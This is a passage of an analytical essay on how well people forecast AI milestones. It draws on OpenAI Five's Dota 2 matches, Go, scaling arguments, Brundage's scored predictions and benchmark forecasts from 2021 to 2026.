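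OpenAI kept training and tested the program privately against three professional teams. It beat Team Lithium three times in October, SG Esports four times in January and Alliance three times in February. Outsiders learned of these ten straight wins only in April, so until then the latest public results were the two losses.

On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five played OG, who had won The International in 2018. It won the first game in 38 minutes and the second in 21. The win came four months before the tournament for which gwern had given the program decent odds. Irpan wrote afterwards that he had thought OG's only chance was a radical change in the restrictions, but his forecast can't be checked because he published it after the match. He also pointed out that OG was no longer the best team. One ranking had it eleventh in the world.

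OG's captain, N0tail, told an interviewer that his team would surely win at least one game if it played five more, and would win very reliably if it could play 50. OG didn't get to play more games against OpenAI Five, but members of the public were able to play it repeatedly.

### The public games

Before OpenAI let everyone play OpenAI Five for four days, Irpan predicted that somebody would find an unusual strategy it couldn't handle. People had already found such strategies against the 2017 bot. At The International, both professional teams that played OpenAI Five had also spent some time trapping its heroes in places it hadn't learned to escape, according to PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International*.

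The program won 99.4% of its public games, counting 3,140 that the human side abandoned. Without those, it won 99.0% and lost 42 games. That is still an overwhelming record, although most of its opponents weren't professionals.

The first team to win was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. Brockman told Motherboard (*OpenAI's Dota 2 Video Game Bots Can Beat Top Players But Lose*, 2019) that successful teams exploited every weakness, gradually built up resources and never fought the program on equal terms. Some of the weaknesses came from the parts of its play that OpenAI had scripted. Irpan was right that people would find ways to win, but they had to work much harder than those who had beaten the 2017 bot by luring its soldiers around the map.

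| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | OpenAI | A "real shot" at beating top professionals in August | Lost both games |
| June 2018 | Irpan | 50% for beating a professional team at The International | Lost both games |
| By July 2018 | Online commenters | Wards, Roshan and more heroes would take another year | OpenAI added them within a month |
| August 2018 | Merity | A win on August 5 and no defeat at The International | Right, then wrong |
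| August 2018 | Fogged | "The bots will win" at The International | Wrong |
| August 2018 | Metaculus | 89% for winning most games at The International | Wrong |
| August 2018 | OpenAI's staff | Under 50% at The International | Lost both games |
| August 2018 | gwern | "Decent odds" at the 2019 International | OpenAI retired the program first, after it beat OG |
| April 2019 | Irpan | Somebody would find a strategy that beat it | 29 teams won games |
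| April 2019 | N0tail | OG would win at least one game in five | Never tested |

The pessimists had mostly underestimated what the method could learn, while the optimists hadn't realized how much better top professionals were than the players OpenAI Five faced on August 5. OpenAI made both mistakes. It started the project expecting to need new algorithms, and later missed its own deadline by about eight months.

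### What changed besides scale

After beating OG, OpenAI wrote that it had expected to need sophisticated ideas such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, but that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". It attributed the improvement from August to April to the eightfold increase in training compute. In OpenAI's tests, the April program won 99.9% of games against the August program, but the tests used a newer version of Dota 2 that only the April program had trained on.

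OpenAI was right that it hadn't needed a new kind of algorithm. Both versions used PPO and an LSTM. But several other things changed between the two matches:

- **The network:** Three days after the second loss, OpenAI doubled the size of the LSTM, which increased the whole network from 44 million to 157 million parameters. This is also a form of scale, but a different one from training for longer.
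- **What the program could observe and do:** OpenAI added information such as when Roshan would reappear. It also let the network, instead of a script, decide when to pay to revive a dead hero.
- **The choice of heroes:** At The International, a third party picked the heroes for both sides. Against OG, OpenAI Five chose its own from a small pool that it knew much better than its opponents did. By its own estimate, OG's first pick in the opening game raised its chance of winning from 53% to 65%.

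The choice of heroes can't explain all the improvement. OpenAI Five won two of its games against Team Lithium and one against SG Esports with the line-ups from The International. It also beat SG Esports twice when both sides had the same heroes.

After the OG match, OpenAI ran an experiment that gives a better idea of how much the other changes mattered. It trained a new program, Rerun, from scratch with the final network, rules and settings. Training took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days of computation, about a fifth of what OpenAI Five had used. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five's final version.

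The version that lost at The International had used about 100 petaflop/s-days. Rerun, which had the improved design, used only one and a half times as much compute and could beat the version that had beaten OG. Beating another program doesn't prove that Rerun would have done equally well against people. Still, the result suggests that much of the eightfold increase in compute was spent on training during the months when the design kept changing, and wasn't necessary once OpenAI knew what to build.

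But that knowledge came from the longer run, and Berner and colleagues wrote that they couldn't have trained Rerun without it. Rerun's 150 petaflop/s-days of computation was also almost 20 times what the 2017 bot had used. A more accurate version of OpenAI's conclusion would be that an existing algorithm was enough when the company combined it with very large amounts of computation and two years of engineering.

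People's knowledge of Dota 2 also contributed. OpenAI's team chose the smaller rewards and used scripts to select which items to buy and which abilities to improve. Good players plan purchases many minutes ahead, so using scripts meant the program didn't have to learn some of the game's longest-term decisions. In training, OpenAI sometimes made the monster Roshan much weaker, because a program that always lost to it would learn to avoid it.

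### Seventeen heroes out of 117

By April 2019, OpenAI had lifted most of the restrictions of the previous June, but it still limited the choice of heroes. With 17 heroes, there are about 4.9 million ways to form two teams of five. With all 117, there are about 2.2 × 10<sup>16</sup>, more than four billion times as many. This matters because each hero's abilities can combine with or counter those of the other nine.

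The limited set of heroes also affected how the program picked its team. OpenAI estimated in advance the program's chance of winning with every possible combination of heroes, then searched for the choice that left the opponents the weakest reply. Irpan noted that this wouldn't work with the full set of heroes, and that OpenAI would have needed a program that learned how to choose.

Before the OG match, OpenAI tried to add more heroes. Going from 5 to 18 had barely slowed the training, so it expected, too optimistically, that adding others would be easy too. After several weeks of training with up to 25 heroes, the program played the new ones about as well as a human at the 95th percentile. It was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match.

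Berner and colleagues later found that early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. They suggested that a program could master a much larger pool with about 20% more training. But they acknowledged that the slowdown might get worse at higher skill levels, where training with 25 heroes had run into difficulty.

The program reacted in about 217 milliseconds on average, close to human speed, but it received everything its team could see at once, while people have to move the camera and click on units. In comments collected by gwern on the first International game, Mike Cook described this as "human-comparable reaction time, but superhuman information processing".

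OpenAI believed it could solve the problems that came with adding heroes. But two days after the OG match, with only the public games still to come, it announced OpenAI Five's retirement from competition. The program had beaten the world champions at a large part of Dota 2, but nobody found out whether more training would have been enough for it to master the full game.

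## What forecasters concluded about scaled-up existing methods

People often conclude from AlphaGo and OpenAI Five that forecasters underestimate what existing methods can do with more computing power. That is little help to forecasters unless they also know which methods will improve, by how much and when. Several writers have given more specific advice, which can be tested against the record of forecasts for Go, StarCraft and Dota 2.

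### Forecasts that depend on inputs

Rémi Coulom guessed "maybe ten years" without specifying who would work on Go during that time or how much they would spend. A month before DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, Brundage argued in *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) that forecasters should treat hardware and human effort as explicit variables. He preferred to speak of several "states of the art" because the best results on an ordinary computer and on the world's largest cluster can differ greatly.

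Brundage also pointed out that a faster machine often gets better results from the same algorithm and lets researchers run more experiments, which helps them find better algorithms.

A simple way to apply this advice is to ask what would happen if someone spent a hundred times as much. Bob Hearn's 2008 calculation, which gave a wait of 32 years, did not account for that possibility.

Some later forecasting models have adjustable inputs. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has separate settings for investment, hardware efficiency and algorithmic progress. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might automate the economy, combines hardware and algorithms into "effective compute", which is computation adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it. *GATE* estimates that each year, better algorithms roughly halve the computation an AI task needs. At that rate, a laboratory that bought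 100 times as much computation in two years would get the effect of about 400 times as much today.

AI progress depends on more than computing power. In a survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers estimated how much slower progress would have been over the previous decade if any one of five inputs had been halved. They thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. But the differences were fairly small, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that some had probably misunderstood the question. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) recommends that even simple models of progress consider both hardware and algorithms.

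Someone making a conditional forecast still has to guess whether anyone will spend the money, and a hundredfold increase may go far beyond anything people have measured. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, which extended trends in language models' test scores, warned that such extrapolations become much less reliable the further they go.

### A conditional forecast for Go in early 2015

Suppose that someone in early 2015 wanted to know whether a program would win a five-game match against a top professional, without a handicap, by the end of 2016. They could have worked it out from public information:

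1. **The gap:** The best programs were 6 dan on KGS and the best players were roughly 9 dan. That is three ranks, or about 690 Elo points.
2. **The trend:** Programs had gained about one rank a year over the long run, but only about 0.3 a year since 2011. Two more years would add between 0.6 and 2 ranks.
3. **More hardware:** Grace had found that doubling a program's computing power added around 100 Elo points, and less at higher levels. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings. At 50 to 100 points each, they would add 1.4 to 2.9 ranks.
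4. **More people:** Grace attributed about half of past progress to software, which gives between 0.15 and 0.5 ranks a year. A team ten times the usual size might work three times as fast, and so add 0.9 to 3 ranks in two years.

The fourth step is the weakest, because nobody had measured how team size affected progress in Go. The percentages below are only illustrative, and anyone choosing them today already knows the result.

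| Scenario | Chance of scenario | Ranks gained by end of 2016 | Chance of winning the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teams and budgets, as before | 50% | 0.6 to 2 | 5% |
| 100 times the hardware, small teams | 10% | 1.7 to 3.9 | 30% |
| 100 times the hardware, a large team | 40% | 2.3 to 5.9 | 60% |

Multiplying the chances in each row and adding the results gives an overall forecast of about 30%. That forecast would have received a poor Brier score of 0.49 when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, but it would still have been far more useful than the mid-2015 forum poll, where the earliest option was 2020.

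Someone who makes a conditional forecast also knows what kind of news to look for, such as Charles Matthews's February 2015 report about DeepMind's Go program. If the forecaster had then raised the chance of the third scenario to 90% and put the remaining 10% on the first, the overall forecast would have risen to about 55%. Someone who had only written "2025" would have had no obvious way to use the report.

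### When a problem needs a new idea

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument for relying on existing general methods. He published it a month before OpenAI Five beat OG. Sutton argued that AI researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from a general method that can use much more computation. He thought two kinds of method, search and learning, seem to improve without limit as computation increases.

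He attributes the mistake to researchers working as if computing power were constant, in which case adding human knowledge would be almost the only way to improve a program. But far more computation becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project.

Go fits this account less well than Sutton suggested. He wrote that attempts to avoid search by using human knowledge proved "irrelevant, or worse, once search was applied effectively at scale". But Go programmers needed a new method, MCTS, before they could search effectively and make good use of faster processors.

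In the cases below, people said or assumed that existing methods would not be enough.

| Problem | What had happened when the old method got more computation | Did it need something new? |
|---|---|---|
| Go before 2006 | Programs barely improved | Yes, MCTS |
| Go, 2012 to 2015 | MCTS programs improved, but by less each time | Yes, though the neural networks that helped already existed |
| Dota 2 before 2018 | Nobody had tried it on the full-length game | No new kind of algorithm |
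| StarCraft II in 2017 | Nobody had tried it at a comparable scale | Hard to say: AlphaStar trained hundreds of competing versions of itself |

Forecasters who said a problem needed a new idea were wrong mainly where nobody had tested existing methods at scale. In Go, programmers had tested them, and the forecasters who said Go needed a new idea were right. They got the dates wrong because they didn't foresee how soon somebody would find one.

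Sutton also says little about when general methods will win. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, all fields in which they eventually did. He doesn't count the methods that failed despite receiving more computation, so a forecaster can't use his essay to estimate how often scaling works.

After OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, Gwern, the pseudonymous writer who had given OpenAI Five "decent odds" at the 2019 International, made a stronger claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, arguing that simply making neural networks like GPT-3 larger gave them abilities that researchers had thought would require complicated designs. GPT-3, which learned to predict the next piece of text, was 117 times as large as its predecessor, GPT-2. It could pick up a new task from a few examples, though OpenAI had not designed it to do so.

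Gwern's advice was to stop looking for ways a method might fail and ask "whether there is any way which it might work". This helps forecasters avoid missing possibilities, but it is a poor way to estimate how likely they are, because an imaginative person can nearly always think of some way. Gwern has also been too optimistic about scale. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* includes a 2022 prediction that the largest image models would become robust against deliberate attacks, with a later note that this was "not yet proven".

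Gwern wrote that AI researchers had no coherent model of progress and did not learn from failed predictions. But the machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 forecast better than this suggests, at least for specific tasks. By early 2023, laboratories had reached about as many milestones as the researchers' answers implied.

### Trends or intuition

In his 2015 paper, Brundage cited Carolyn Mullins's review of past technology forecasts, which found that quantitative forecasts were generally more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts more accurate than long-term ones. Luke Muehlhauser of the Open Philanthropy Project, which funds research on AI risks, relied on the same review. But Muehlhauser (2016) gave very little weight to a popular kind of extrapolation that predicts human-level AI will arrive when computers match the human brain's processing power. Estimates of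 that power differ enormously, and forecasters who add a few years for the difficulty of writing the software are guessing at the most important number.

The Go forecasts show the same difference between kinds of trend. Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in programs' measured strength and predicted a date about a year too early, while Hearn extended only the growth in computing power and was decades too late. Measured strength already reflects improvements in hardware, software and effort, so a forecaster who extends it doesn't need to know how much each contributed. But the trend will be misleading if the effort suddenly changes, as it did when DeepMind took up Go.

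In January 2017, Brundage made a set of forecasts with a confidence level for each, and a year later he scored them publicly in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018). The Atari percentages in the table compare a program's score with that of a professional game tester, which counts as 100%.

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score between 300% and 500% | 80% | True |
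| Best median Atari score between 400% and 500% | 60% | True |
| Best mean Atari score between 1,500% and 4,000% | 60% | True |
| A program matches an earlier Atari program using 5% of the data | 70% | True |
| Superhuman play in Labyrinth, a set of 3D tasks | 60% | True |
| No person beats AlphaGo in a five-game match | 90% | True |
| No human-level AI | 95% | True |
| Superhuman play in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False |
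| An impressive advance in transfer learning | 70% | False |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | False |
| One of the top three StarCraft contest programs uses deep learning | 60% | False |

Brundage calculated a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 he would have got by always answering 50%. His calculation included a secondary forecast about transfer learning that he had said he would leave out. Without it, the score is 0.21. Someone who knew only that 7 of the 11 forecasts would come true, and gave each a 64% chance, would have scored 0.23.

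Brundage's forecasts were most accurate where he could extend a trend on a graph. The three forecasts about Atari scores average 0.12, though the first two depended on the same result and so count as little more than one success. His forecasts about Montezuma's Revenge, transfer learning (using what a program learned in one task to help with another) and speech recognition average 0.45. Brundage blamed some of these errors on trusting a few experts who were optimistic about AI, and on assuming that a fashionable research area would soon produce results. But researchers may choose a problem partly because it is hard.

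All four of his wrong forecasts were too optimistic. He noted that this was partly because of how he had phrased them. For example, a forecast of a score above 120% in Montezuma's Revenge can be wrong only if progress is slower than predicted.

Even the Atari successes depended on extra computation. Marc Bellemare, the Atari expert who helped Brundage judge the results, thought that all three forecasts about scores would have been false if the comparison had used equal computing power. Marking them false raises Brundage's score from 0.21 to 0.30, which is worse than always answering 50%. His trend lines had correctly predicted the Atari scores, but they didn't separate gains from better algorithms from gains due to more computation, even though his own 2015 paper had recommended doing so.

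One forecast was still open when he wrote the review. He had given a 50% chance that a program would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018, and had suggested that this might happen through existing reinforcement learning, recent work on hierarchical methods, and more hardware and researchers. AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch in December 2018, less than three weeks before the deadline. DeepMind didn't announce the win until late January, so anyone who judged the forecast on New Year's Day would have marked it false. Marking it true or false makes almost no difference to his score, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

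### Results that look distant until they arrive

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that even the people closest to a breakthrough often don't see it coming. His subject was AI with abilities as broad as a person's, but his examples came from other technologies. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one.

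Yudkowsky's explanation is that "decades away" often means only "I don't see how to do it", which people can think fifty years before a result or two years before it. He also argued that the date depends on what the best-informed team knows, while most forecasters have only average knowledge. For example, Metaculus users seem to have given only about a 30% chance that a program would beat a professional in 2016, at a time when DeepMind's AlphaGo had already beaten one in private.

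He once asked a panel of AI experts, who had been agreeing that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody could manage within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said that programs would not reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. Within months a new program reached about 70%, which surprised people but didn't refute the forecast. The question is useful because it turns a vague belief that something is far away into a claim that people can soon check.

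A reader commenting on the essay reasonably objected that being surprised by an event doesn't prove someone forecast it badly. If someone rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1, the expected wait is 20 rolls, even immediately before the 1 comes up.

The same reasoning makes Coulom's forecast look better. AlphaGo beat Fan 19 months after he made it. If "maybe ten years" meant a 50% chance within ten years, with the same chance each year until a win happened, the chance of a win that early was about 10%. Events with a 10% chance happen fairly often. Many people were wrong about AlphaGo, but they were all wrong about the same event, so their errors are closer to one surprise than to dozens.

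This defence works only for forecasters who meant a range of dates. Someone who expects to wait 20 rolls for a 1 should still give a 10% chance of seeing it in the next two. Most of the Go forecasters gave a single date, which left their readers to guess how likely an early result was. Yudkowsky thought confident predictions were rarely possible more than a year or two ahead. He didn't conclude that distant forecasts mean a result is near, because people had been predicting for decades that AGI was fifty years away.

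### Failed optimism

Wright and Fermi were both too pessimistic, but people who were too optimistic are just as easy to find. In 1957, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years for one to beat the champion. In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be taking over the most difficult scientific problems by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his estimate to 1994, give or take ten years. Muehlhauser (2016) collected these forecasts in a separate study of the lessons of past AI predictions.

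He also found that people exaggerate the early optimism. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another AI pioneer, as saying there would be a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained other obvious errors. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50 years.

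People sometimes remember failed optimism as well as surprises. Muehlhauser thought researchers remembered the early failures and became more careful because of them. That may have contributed to cautious forecasts about games, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

This selective memory is easier to see with Go and Dota 2. Coulom's ten-year estimate became famous, but few people recall that a 2012 forum poll was too optimistic about Zen, or that Metaculus users were confident in OpenAI Five before it lost at The International. A forecaster who studied only the famous cases would learn to move every predicted date earlier, and would have done worse on the Zen and OpenAI Five questions.

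Muehlhauser also suspected that people who have no idea how long a technology will take choose something between 10 and 50 years, because less than ten feels too soon without a clear path and more than fifty feels overconfident. He was discussing human-level AI, but the same habit could explain why so many people independently said "ten years" about Go, in which case the number was less informative than it seemed.

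### Why games are a favourable case

A program can practise Go or Dota 2 as much as its developers can afford, and every game ends with a clear result that a computer can read without human help. Developers can therefore give a program more experience largely by spending more money.

Many other tasks lack one or both of them. Brundage thought speech recognition might have reached his target with more recordings, but people first had to make and transcribe them. Transfer learning had no agreed measure of success, so he had to ask an expert whether the year's progress was impressive. Grace had warned in 2013 that easily measured abilities may improve faster than others, so measured progress tends to overstate the progress people care about.

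Unlimited practice and a clear score are not always enough for a program to learn a game. Montezuma's Revenge has both, but a player must perform a long series of correct actions before scoring any points. A program that starts by acting at random almost never gets that far, so it has almost nothing to learn from. OpenAI avoided this problem in Dota 2 by giving its program smaller, earlier rewards.

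Tasks other than games can have similar advantages. GPT-3 learned by predicting text from the internet, which supplied an enormous amount of practice, and each prediction could be scored against the actual next word. To judge a claim that an existing method will work at a larger scale, a forecaster can therefore check where the additional experience will come from and whether a computer can score it automatically.

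## Whether forecasts of AI milestones did better from 2021 to 2026

By 2021, forecasters could learn from AlphaGo, OpenAI Five and GPT-3. Forecasting methods had also improved. Organisers now asked for probabilities, fixed the date and the measure in advance, and often paid for accuracy. Forecasters still badly underestimated progress in mathematics, but they came close on several other tests and expected too much of AI in some real-world work.

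### Competition maths in 2022

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four tests. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. The tests included MATH, which consists of maths competition problems, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from high school to postgraduate exams.

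*AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the forecasts for June 30, 2022, with the results. The best program had scored 6.9% on MATH when the contest began. The forecasters predicted 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. They had considered both results extremely unlikely. They slightly underestimated progress in recognising videos and overestimated it in recognising images altered to fool the program.

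The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. The result appeared on the last day the forecasts covered. Until then the record had been about 7%, so if the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The longer-range forecasts were too low regardless of the exact date. Hypermind's forecasters had expected scores to pass 50% only in 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly optimistic.

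Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which explains part of the error. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety's software had no such limit, and Minerva's score in 2022 was still around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

When Steinhardt's group released the MATH benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what programs could do. A reader of Steinhardt's post recalled that in 2021 the only published results on MATH came from GPT-2 and GPT-3. Low scores from so few attempts were weak evidence about what a larger or better-trained model would do. Researchers had judged long games like Dota 2 in much the same way, on similarly thin evidence.

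Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023, which were much better. The result on MATH, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the result on MMLU was at the 66th. He had listed possible sources of improvement and estimated how much each might add. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that he was right to expect most of the gain on MMLU to come from scaling up, though he slightly underestimated it. Metaculus users did a little better than he did.

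Hypermind's forecasters again predicted MMLU scores that were far too low. At one point their median forecast was 72.5%, and Steinhardt publicly objected that combining two existing models should already give 74.2%.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes from this experiment that machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the evidence is weak. No group of researchers had registered forecasts for the first year, so Steinhardt judged them from informal conversations. In the second year he looked at specialists who had entered a formal tournament and may already have been better forecasters.

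### Specialists against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran that tournament in 2022. The 169 participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of predicting world events. Four of the questions that now have answers were about AI test scores or contests. One was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

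| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists did better on all four, perhaps partly because they knew about recent results. In their first forecasts, the superforecasters gave a 95% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%. They hadn't taken into account that Minerva had just reached 50.3%, and they raised their forecasts later in the tournament.

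The specialists may also have expected more progress in every field. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and specialists 600,000. So the specialists were closer on AI, where progress was fast, but further off on climate technology, where it was slow. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

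Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to questions about quantities that change slowly, so the finding doesn't show that the algorithm would have predicted the Olympiad gold. The four AI results aren't independent, because they all depended on the rapid improvement of language models.

Forecasts of the Olympiad result got better as it came closer. In late 2024, 15 people answering Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* gave a median date of November 2025. Their question was stricter because it required a model the public could use.

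### A better year for forecasters

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI progress in 2025. The 421 who answered were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid progress. Half thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
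|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
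| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less remarkable than the starting score of 2% makes it look, because many forecasters had more recent information. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3, which scored 24%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 275 of 413 participants answered after the announcement. They had to foresee a rise of 17 points from o3's score, rather than 39 points from the starting score.

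Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. Some of the most convinced expected too much, including AI Futures Project staff who overestimated progress on SWE-bench and RE-Bench. On Cybench, by contrast, several participants wrongly predicted that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would draw attention to the dangers of their models.

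### FrontierMath in 2026

The FrontierMath benchmark has four tiers of problems. Those in the first three resemble problems a doctoral student in mathematics might work on for several days, and those in Tier 4 are much harder. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has 339 members, about the first three tiers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%.

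Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% in June 2026, three and a half years before 2030. Traders on Manifold, a play-money betting site, had been a little less pessimistic. In December 2024, they gave a 29% chance of "yes" on the question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?*

On Tier 4, forecasters were wrong over a much shorter period. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026* listed the best score as 18.8% on December 21, 2025. In February 2026, the 24 traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* expected a top score of about 64% by the end of the year and gave a 4% chance of 90% or more. In May, 33 traders on Manifold expected about 68% and still gave a 4% chance of 90% or more. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98% in September. The 4% forecast gets a Brier score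 of 0.92, where the worst possible score is 1.

Part of this rise came from corrections to the test. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that an audit found errors in 42% of the problems across all four tiers, and that every model scored higher on the corrected version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrected and 7 deleted problems in Tier 4. A trader who in May expected scores to top out well below 100% may have been right about the old version. But the market's rules allowed for an updated test of similar difficulty, and most forecasters presumably meant to predict AI's performance on problems with correct answers.

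### A Millennium Prize Problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public whether AI would solve one of them or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The other groups gave similar answers, so specialists had no clear advantage.

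On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The problem asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model.

In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), many of the experts who gave low chances doubted that existing language models could do such creative work, and several said it would take "entirely new architectures". David Levy and others had said much the same about Go, and were partly right. The mathematics forecasters are harder to judge because OpenAI's model was unreleased and may have included new methods.

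Another argument was that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, but those people were mathematicians working alone or in small groups. None of the main reasons LEAP lists covers what might happen if a company set thousands of agents to work on a single problem. Coulom's and Hearn's forecasts for Go had the same gap.

The more optimistic experts often cited a remark from January 2025 by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. He said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. Ten years earlier, another of his remarks had been the best public clue about Go. This time, a rival was the first to solve one of the problems, 20 months after he spoke.

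Mathematicians had some reason to question whether OpenAI's proof settled the matter, because it uses a smooth outside force to make the fluid blow up. Scientific American reported that the proof solves the problem as the Clay Institute wrote it, but that many experts imagine the problem without such a force, so some might call the proof a loophole.

Some experts had given low chances for a different reason. The Clay Institute must wait at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. A forecaster who took "solve" to mean winning the prize could therefore reasonably have given almost no chance of that happening by 2027. The 2015 forum poll about "9 dan" was similarly ambiguous.

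### Trends that sped up

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence predicted that by December a model would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best model at the time could manage tasks of about five hours. The growth trend since 2019 pointed to slightly less than 20 hours by December, so the forecast already assumed some acceleration. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) says that by early March the forecast seemed clearly too cautious.

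LEAP's members made a similar error that spring. Between April 20 and May 11, they forecast the length of the longest tasks a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The starting figure was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

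Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, close to the long-run rate. The experts seem to have extended the trend correctly, but progress sped up. The 2025 forecasters made a similar mistake about revenue. Many assumed it would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Unlike Coulom, who could not have known that DeepMind would spend so much on Go, these forecasters knew that companies were spending enormous sums on AI and still expected past growth rates to continue.

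People moved their dates earlier after such surprises. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. Those surveyed a year later gave the same chance by 2047. Superforecasters on LEAP have also moved further than its experts. In spring 2026, the superforecasters expected a model to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, so the earlier dates may not be more accurate.

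### Forecasts that were too high

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then improves very quickly, is the best-known recent forecast to have predicted faster progress than has occurred. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a follow-up by the same authors, found that progress was about 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, something expected in two years would take 2.2 to 2.9 years. That is a small error compared with Coulom's, though most of the dramatic events it predicts are set at later dates.

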